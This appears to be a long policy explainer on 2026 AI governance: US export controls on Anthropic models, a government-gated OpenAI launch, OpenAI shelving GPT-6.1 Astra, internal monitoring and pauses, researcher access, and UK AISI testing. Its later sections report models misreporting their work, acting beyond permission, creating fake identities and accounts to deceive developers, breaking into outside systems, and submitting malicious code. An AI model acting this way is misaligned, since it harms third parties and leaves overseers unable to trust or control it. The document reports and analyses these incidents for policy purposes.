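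| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### How an export control stopped a domestic product

US export rules cover technology as well as physical goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. If using Fable 5 counts as receiving controlled technology, then giving a French engineer in California access to it counts as an export to France.

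Commerce normally gives the public notice and time to comment before it changes such rules. Lawfare explains that it can skip this step by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. Brian Egan notes in Just Security that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A chip exporter knows where its shipments are going, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users whose nationality it didn't know, so a rule about foreigners took the models away from Americans too.

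It is doubtful that the law extends this far. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) said export controls had never before been applied to the mere use of a model. Fable 5's users received its answers but never its weights. Yet the letter, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out, covered the models themselves and did not specify which answers contained controlled technology.

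On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Commerce to ask which legal powers it had relied on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic objected publicly but complied. Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days, which ended the dispute but did not settle how far Commerce's power extends.

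### Who lost access and who got it back first

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access less than two weeks after getting it. The letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic kept its other models available, so early testers who still used Mythos Preview could continue.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed roughly 100 companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Anthropic described them as US organizations and said it was still working with the government to restore access for international partners. In April Anthropic had chosen who could use its strongest model. By late June it also needed the government's permission, so a European bank that wanted access had to persuade both.

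The directive would have treated foreign researchers worse than the shutdown did. If an American professor and her Indian doctoral student had been running an experiment on Fable 5 together, and Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the professor could have continued but the student would have needed a licence to use the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check the nationality of AI users. In a university, such controls would mean separating the members of a research group by nationality.

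Security experts also objected that limiting access put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Banning Mythos 5 took a tool away from approved partners who were fixing flaws, but it did little against criminals unless they had broken into a partner's account.

### How dangerous the bypass was

Amazon was the company that had alarmed officials. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

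Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and most of this account comes from it. But Amazon and the government had seen the same evidence and could have contradicted such specific claims. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The new safeguards block Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but they also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming than the old ones did.

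Officials did not have these results on 12 June, and a temporary ban can make sense when the danger is uncertain. The invented figures in the section on Mythos Preview give a rough idea of how likely the danger had to be to justify the ban. Suppose Anthropic lost revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year, and a serious bypass added $50 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. The chance of a serious bypass would then have to be at least 20% for the ban to be worth Anthropic's loss. If customers lost as much as Anthropic did, the chance would have to be at least 40%.

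A few days of testing could have shown the chance was much lower. CAISI already had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass by the time of the ban.

Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. Under the letter, an American criminal could have used Fable 5 but a British hospital could not. Officials may have restricted access by nationality because export law gave them power over foreigners but they had no comparable power over a domestic release.

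### GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI proposed customers, and the government approved them. OpenAI didn't publish their names or say what kinds of organizations they were.

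The public evidence of danger was limited. OpenAI had used 700,000 GPU-hours to attack its own system and find weaknesses. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the strongest version found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its own safety framework, according to Fortune (2026). The agencies were still designing the government's threshold.

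Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news". OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). CAISI tested the model, and on 8 July the administration cleared it for a broad launch, Axios reported. The public got access the next day, 13 days after the approved customers.

OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what happened to a company that refused to pause. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing regime that companies can't opt out of. The threat may not have been the only reason OpenAI agreed. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and already expected it might need to stagger the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*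 (2026). OpenAI also needs good relations with the government, which is both its customer and its regulator.

### The unpublished framework

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, but has not published it. Participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the details, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. Companies that the White House didn't invite to its briefings had to rely on leaks.

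Axios reported that during the 30-day review, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, so it may be hard to tell who made a decision.

The framework covers closed models that companies submit. It doesn't restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and it gives Chinese companies no reason to take part. One source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". So the companies that delay their models may be the ones that depend most on Washington, whether or not their models are the most dangerous.

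Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued four agencies on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The lawsuit seeks information about the framework and does not ask the court to strike it down. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information in early November.

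In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article from October, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The article's open questions include which models the framework covers, who may see the framework, and whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the framework prevents such sharing, allied governments will have to rely on American tests of models their citizens use.

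A Semafor columnist is more forgiving. He concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but thinks there is not yet much to hide because the government is still working out how to judge these models. There are also good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. A company that knew the exact hacking tests could train a model to do badly on them, and the tests might describe useful attacks. But these reasons wouldn't justify hiding the legal basis, the rules for choosing partners or the time limit for a decision.

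### The case for public authority

A dangerous release would harm many people who are not customers or shareholders of the company responsible. Patients at a hospital that criminals attack with an AI model have no vote on the developer's board, but they can vote for a government. A government can make rules for every company, including those that take fewer precautions than Anthropic. Officials may also know about threats and weak points in national defences that they can't share with a company.

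Organizations that disagree about much else accept some version of this argument. The Brennan Center (2026), a liberal legal institute, thinks the government must be involved when AI poses serious risks to national security, though it called the ban on foreigners "chaotic". The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute welcomed the order because it would standardize the early-access programmes that companies had created. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is set out in law and "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

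An elected administration has a better claim to decide for the public than a company has. But voters can't judge a decision whose rules and reasons they aren't allowed to see, and Congress never voted on this system. Secrecy therefore weakens this claim more than it would weaken one based only on officials' expertise.

### Favouritism and appeal

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military use of Claude, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June ban "arbitrary" and the worst version of a licensing regime. The dispute makes retaliation plausible, but there are other explanations. Amazon's report did exist, Anthropic had refused to pause, and the government soon restricted OpenAI as well. The government still treated the two companies very differently. OpenAI negotiated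 a limited launch over several weeks, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using.

Conner, who is also vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, imagines two possible future abuses in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner gives no evidence that either has happened, but argues that outsiders might never find out if the rules are unpublished.

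An excluded organization also has little recourse. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company might still sue under other laws, as Anthropic could have done over the export controls, but a lawsuit can easily outlast an 18-day ban. A foreign university that lost access would have even less chance in court, because the government's letter wasn't addressed to it. Applicants that Anthropic rejects for Mythos can't appeal to an outside body either, but they can at least try another company, whereas the government can restrict every American developer at once.

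Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Under such a law, Commerce could still have acted within hours on 12 June. It would then have had to show a judge the Amazon report, and Anthropic could have replied that Haiku 4.5 wrote the same code. Judges are not experts on software flaws and might defer to officials who mention national security, so the value of their review would depend largely on whether they could call on independent testers.

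A slower and more careful process would also have drawbacks. RANE warns that restricting American models could help Chinese rivals, and Kimi K2.7 had matched Fable 5 on the flaws that caused the ban. Conner describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

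## GPT-6.1 Astra: a company holds back a finished model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model had done badly in alignment tests, and OpenAI apparently made the decision without government pressure. OpenAI may have lost little revenue by withholding the finished model, because the model's faults would have annoyed paying customers and OpenAI had a replacement out by November.

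### What the tests found

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal story, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

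Each fault makes the other more serious. If an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) sends a company's files to an outside service and leaves this out of its report, the user may never find out.

Jain's description doesn't specify how much worse the model was or what score would have been good enough. The predecessor wasn't necessarily a high standard either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra the company's "most aligned model to date". OpenAI had given its models extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding computers instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

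On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The model invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

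### The replacement

Customers waited at most two months longer than planned for a new Astra model. OpenAI also intended to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, so it kept most of what it had paid for.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI released the models anyway, with extra instructions in Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

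Failing to mention a missing file and hiding an unauthorized action are both failures to report honestly, though the first may be much less serious. Such failures were one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell how far the model improved and how far OpenAI relaxed its standard.

### Two pauses and a stricter review

OpenAI had already slowed down twice that year, both times because of what its models did inside the company.

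| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had held back for longer |
| 3 September | It begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | It pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
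| 28 September | It shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | It ends the second pause |
| November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The first pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers better and monitor more of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

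The second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI can stop model output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. 日本時事新聞 also reported both measures in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

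A model must now pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power also use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called matching the rigor of those industries' safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged how hard it would be.

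Reviewing a model before staff use it may matter more than reviewing it before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, without the safeguards that customers' versions had. OpenAI's later tests suggested those safeguards would have prevented the attack. Withholding a dangerous model from the public removes only part of the risk if the company still lets hundreds of copies run on its own computers.

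### Why OpenAI might have held back anyway

A selfish decider compares the gain from releasing now with its own share of the expected harm. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the gain was probably small, because OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna and so already had new models to sell (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

As an invented example, suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought in an extra $500 million a month, and a serious incident would have cost OpenAI $20 billion in customers, lawsuits and market value. Waiting two months for the next model would have cost $1 billion, so withholding Astra would have made financial sense if releasing it added more than 5 percentage points to the chance of such an incident. If the next model had been a year away, waiting would have cost $6 billion and the threshold would have been 30 points. It is therefore much easier for a company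 to be careful when its next model is nearly ready.

OpenAI would also have borne an unusually large share of the harm, because a business can stop paying for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. By contrast, the danger from Mythos Preview fell mostly on people who had never been Anthropic's customers.

The risk of lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason to be careful. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This was seven weeks after the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI could have expected such a case. If it had released the model and an agent had then caused damage, the failed tests would have been valuable evidence for the plaintiffs. The researchers who raised concerns therefore had some leverage even over managers who cared only about money.

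The government could also intervene, as it had in June when it restricted the launch of GPT-5.6. By September OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that the reports do not link those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra, but another incident would have been harder to excuse.

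Publicity is a weaker explanation. Jackson expected people to accuse OpenAI of trying to excite investors, but noted that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The news also came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for developers.

The pauses are better evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept expense and delays for safety, because they held up research on future models as well as one product. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays". But it adopted these measures after a public embarrassment. Before the break-in, it hadn't monitored all training in which models could use tools.

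### Anthropic's dropped commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic still insisted in August that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, days before OpenAI announced its first pause.

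The race model partly supports this argument, since a leader that stops may let a more reckless developer take the lead. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them stops. The argument also relies on Anthropic's own judgment of other developers, as the limit on Fable 5 does.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the dropped commitment. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and some people who want AI to advance faster. The signatures show wide distrust of Anthropic, but they don't settle whether a pause by one company would make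 anyone safer.

Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from the public two months after dropping the commitment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Neither company has firmly promised to pause when pausing is expensive, which is when such a promise matters most.

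### Who inside each company can say no

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Jain explained the GPT-6.1 Astra decision to the press, but under this procedure the leadership had the final say.

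The committee has the formal power to halt a release, a condition the attorney general of Delaware secured when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI's non-profit foundation also kept the right to appoint the company's board. But formal power may not be enough. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employees who own shares can push a company toward caution or toward growth.

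The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they don't profit when a release raises the stock's price. According to Fortune's report on the company's October filing to go public, the seven founders hold one special share through a joint company, and that share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days.

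This protects Anthropic from shareholders who might demand a quick release, but it also prevents them from stopping a reckless one. The trust can choose directors who would block a reckless release, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a particular model. Although the trust's power has no end date, it can be amended.

Jackson accepts that OpenAI was probably right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but still thinks it "negligent and naive" to rely on private companies for such decisions. He points out that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which trail the leaders, have strong reasons to ignore safety concerns in order to catch up.

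### Why companies can't easily slow down together

If each company fears losing ground by pausing alone, they could agree to pause together, though US antitrust law makes this risky. A company can lawfully hold back its own model, but an agreement between competitors to release less, or later, can hurt customers much as an agreement to raise prices does.

In September Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

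The subscribers will have to show that the companies had an agreement, since rivals are allowed to hold the same opinion and say so in public. But if there was an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price argued before the US Supreme Court that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because competitors can't legally decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

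There is a good reason for that rule. The leading AI companies would all save money by racing each other less, and a safety pact could give them an excuse to do so. The pact could also set limits that suit them and hurt smaller rivals.

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before building anything more capable. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

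Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could clarify, for example, that companies may share test methods and incident reports, which restricts competition much less than agreeing on release dates. A law requiring the same review of every company would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

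### How much one withheld model proves

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra disproves the claim that a frontier company will always release a finished model, but it is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives. Suppose an observer initially thought OpenAI was equally likely to put public safety first or to care only about profit. If a safety-first company would shelve such a model 95% of the time, and a profit-seeking company would do so 70% of the time because it would lose little money, the decision should raise the observer's confidence that OpenAI puts safety first from 50% to only about 58%. If shelving the model would lose so much money that a profit-seeking company would do it just 10% of the time, that confidence should rise to about 90%.

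OpenAI's willingness to hold back a model would face a harder test if it had no replacement coming, a rival was ahead, and the danger fell mostly on people who weren't customers. Outsiders also don't know how many other models OpenAI released after they barely passed its tests. OpenAI could make its next decision easier to judge by publishing the pass mark before it runs the tests and the scores afterwards, whether or not it releases the model.

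## Company programmes that give outside researchers access

Researchers outside the frontier companies can use many models free or cheaply, but they rarely get the access they need to find out why a model behaves as it does. A few testing organizations get more access if the developer consents. Even Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that usually tests new models before release, could not get access to several of them in September 2026.

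### What different studies need

In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) looked at which kinds of access earlier studies had used and interviewed AI researchers about what mattered most for their work. They found that lack of access to relevant models often limited research, but that needs varied greatly between fields. The table lists the main kinds of access, with a study that each makes possible.

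| Kind of access | What the researcher can do | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send requests and record the answers | Does an image generator copy protected works? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Could extremists adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda? |
| Inspecting and modifying internals | Read and change the model's inner activity | Which part of a model produces a false statement? |
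| Stable versions | Go back to exactly the same model | Does another team get the same result a year later? |
| Training information | Examine the data and how the developer used them | Do the training images include child abuse? |

In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an open dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Outsiders can't check a closed model's data this way. With support from the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) studied six developers in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*. They explain that leading companies withhold training data for legal, reputational and competitive reasons.

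Stable versions matter because companies also change the software around the model. OpenAI's Dall-E and Google's Gemini once had a filter that added words to users' requests to make pictures of people more diverse. A researcher who measured racial bias in those pictures without knowing about the filter would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the underlying model.

Researchers sometimes need versions of a model that customers never see. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) recommends letting outside testers use models without their safeguards, to learn what a model could do if users got past them. It also recommends access to whole families of models. Researchers at Cornell needed such access in 2019 to compare how credible people found text from different versions of GPT-2.

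Testers need information and time as well as access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats these as separate needs. A tester who gets a model without safeguards two days before launch may find less than one who has used the ordinary version for two months.

### Free use for academics

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would give academics free use of its frontier models, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the programme would start with 10,000 researchers that summer and grow to 100,000 through 2027.

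OpenAI selects the institutions, which must be degree-granting colleges or universities with a high level of research activity. Researchers there must prove their affiliation and describe their current research and how they would use the models. Approved researchers can invite up to four colleagues, who also take up places. If each invited four, OpenAI would need to approve only 2,000 applicants to fill the first 10,000 places.

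Independent research institutes such as Arc, which built Evo 2, don't seem to qualify for OpenAI's programme. But the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which awards no degrees, was among the first institutions with access, so OpenAI appears willing to make exceptions.

Participants in OpenAI's programme get ChatGPT and Codex, with higher usage limits and help from specialists. This could be very useful to a biologist analysing a genome or a mathematician stuck on a proof, but it is much less useful to someone studying the models themselves. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning, access to model internals, information about training or continued access to old versions. It also doesn't mention API credits, which researchers need to send thousands of automated requests.

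The programme fits OpenAI's stated aim of speeding up science. It also brings the company feedback from experts and may turn them into long-term users. Universities are already customers. In November the University of California was buying ChatGPT Edu for all its students and faculty as part of a $1.2 million agreement that some faculty called "unwise", according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026).

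Researchers who study models have mostly relied on smaller programmes. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection all took applications for subsidized API access. Anthropic needed about four weeks to review an application and OpenAI four to six. Anthropic's current programme excludes unreleased models. Its separate schemes for security teams and life scientists are meant for people who use Claude in their work.

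Google had no subsidized programme in 2024. Academics could use its free public products within limits or pay for the API like other customers. It did better on stability, because it offered fixed versions of Gemini and published their withdrawal dates. Google is less open about its outside testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors.

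### How companies choose researchers

Harrington and Vermeulen interviewed outside researchers and compared the six companies' published policies. They concluded that developers control who gets access and can favour research that matches their own priorities or threatens their business less. Applicants usually had to describe their plans. A company has good reasons to ask for this, but it can also use the descriptions to reject a study that might embarrass it.

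The evidence that companies had this opportunity is clearer than the evidence that they abused it. OpenAI and Cohere told applicants which topics interested them most. Inflection invited biosecurity experts to test its model because it considered biology a high-risk field, which seems reasonable. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers for GPT-4 were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain, and it later recruited more widely.

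Harrington and Vermeulen cite Longpre and colleagues, who found a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes. Longpre and colleagues also suggested that backlogs arose partly because companies assigned few resources to reviewing applications. A backlog hurts a doctoral student with a deadline more than a well-connected professor who can email someone at the company. Besiroglu and colleagues similarly worry that access programmes could entrench the inequalities they are supposed to reduce.

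Specialist testers have more access than most academics but depend just as much on the developer for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research as examples of outsiders that have had deeper access. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards before release. But an Apollo evaluator commented on a 2026 forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, that Apollo didn't have a version of Fable 5 without its limits on AI research.

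In the same discussion, a METR employee wrote that always having to work under those limits would seriously hinder METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research. METR had not said publicly whether Anthropic had exempted it. Another commenter defended this silence, arguing that companies might become less generous if every exemption brought them similar requests. But if evaluators don't disclose what access they lack, the public can't judge how thorough their tests were.

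### Closed accounts and safe harbours

Researchers who test safeguards have to try to make a model do things the developer forbids, so to the developer they look like criminals. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney closed several accounts of researchers checking whether its image generator copied copyrighted works, and did not refund them.

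Researchers may also worry about lawsuits. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer without authorization and lets companies sue people who do. Social media companies have threatened researchers under this law for collecting data automatically. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*, ruling that people with legitimate access to a database don't break it merely by using that access for an improper purpose.

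Harrington and Vermeulen therefore think that sending forbidden requests from an ordinary account may break only the company's terms of service. The Justice Department has also said it won't prosecute good-faith security research under the act. But no court has settled how the act applies to tests of AI models, and companies could still try to sue under it or under copyright law. Even a small risk of a lawsuit can discourage a student who has no lawyer.

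A legal safe harbour would reduce this risk. The company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and report their findings responsibly. In 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic of the six companies explicitly offered one for security research, such as finding a way to steal users' data. It was unclear whether any of the six protected safety research, such as showing that a model gives dangerous medical advice. Longpre and colleagues also want companies to run a proper appeals process and commit to restoring the accounts of good-faith researchers.

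Some respondents to a US government inquiry wanted a safe harbour for researchers written into law, according to NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*. A law would protect researchers from every company, including those that would never promise a safe harbour themselves.

Companies might worry that criminals would pose as researchers, so a safe harbour could apply only to people who identify themselves and report their findings. Companies could still block dangerous requests. They have already tested this kind of arrangement at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, where Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a large public testing event. The organizers used secure laptops, and the companies set up access so that inappropriate requests would not lead to bans.

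A safe harbour protects researchers who already have access, but it doesn't require a company to give anyone more. A scientist who needs to inspect a model's internals would still have to ask the company for access to them.

### Legal rights in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and assess their systemic risks. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. The act gives academics no general right to use or inspect a model. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to give evaluators adequate resources, but university researchers can't rely on that to get access unless a company has engaged them as evaluators.

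The Digital Services Act comes closer to giving researchers a right of access. Under Article 40, they can request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that this access could extend to AI products that Microsoft, Google or Meta build into their platforms. Two non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, tested the idea by asking Microsoft for data that included the public's use of its Copilot assistant.

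If such requests succeed, academics could get some of the records of real use that they now mostly lack. They could then learn, for example, how often people ask a chatbot about an election and what it tells them. But the right concerns data about platforms, so it probably wouldn't help a researcher who wants to fine-tune a model or study one that a company sells only through an API.

### The UK AI Security Institute

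AISI is a good test of voluntary access because it has expert staff, public funding and government backing. If a company can refuse to give AISI access, an ordinary university is unlikely to be able to insist on it.

In 2023 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their advanced models before release. By April 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all released new models without first letting it test them. Companies reportedly worried that other countries would demand the same access, and wanted to know how the institute ran its tests and how long these would take. Google and Anthropic later gave it early access to some models.

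The institute had much better access by July 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

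| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 August | AISI publishes its report on the incident |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House asked both companies to hold back new models from AISI |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed this |
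| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2, after AISI has tested an early version |

Anthropic seems to have withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute because of US policy rather than to punish it for an embarrassing report. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that the company neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to the July findings. But Anthropic had said that the model was available only to US organizations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. A senior US official then told Politico that testing by the US government first had been "our policy with every new frontier model", as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models.

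Government pressure is therefore the more likely explanation, though it doesn't fit perfectly. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model the same week it did not receive Mythos 5.1. US officials may have finished with Astra earlier, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official claimed.

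The policy change in October also came from Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that American developers could again share models with AISI before release without coming into conflict with the administration. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) drew on such pre-release testing to warn that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor were weakening.

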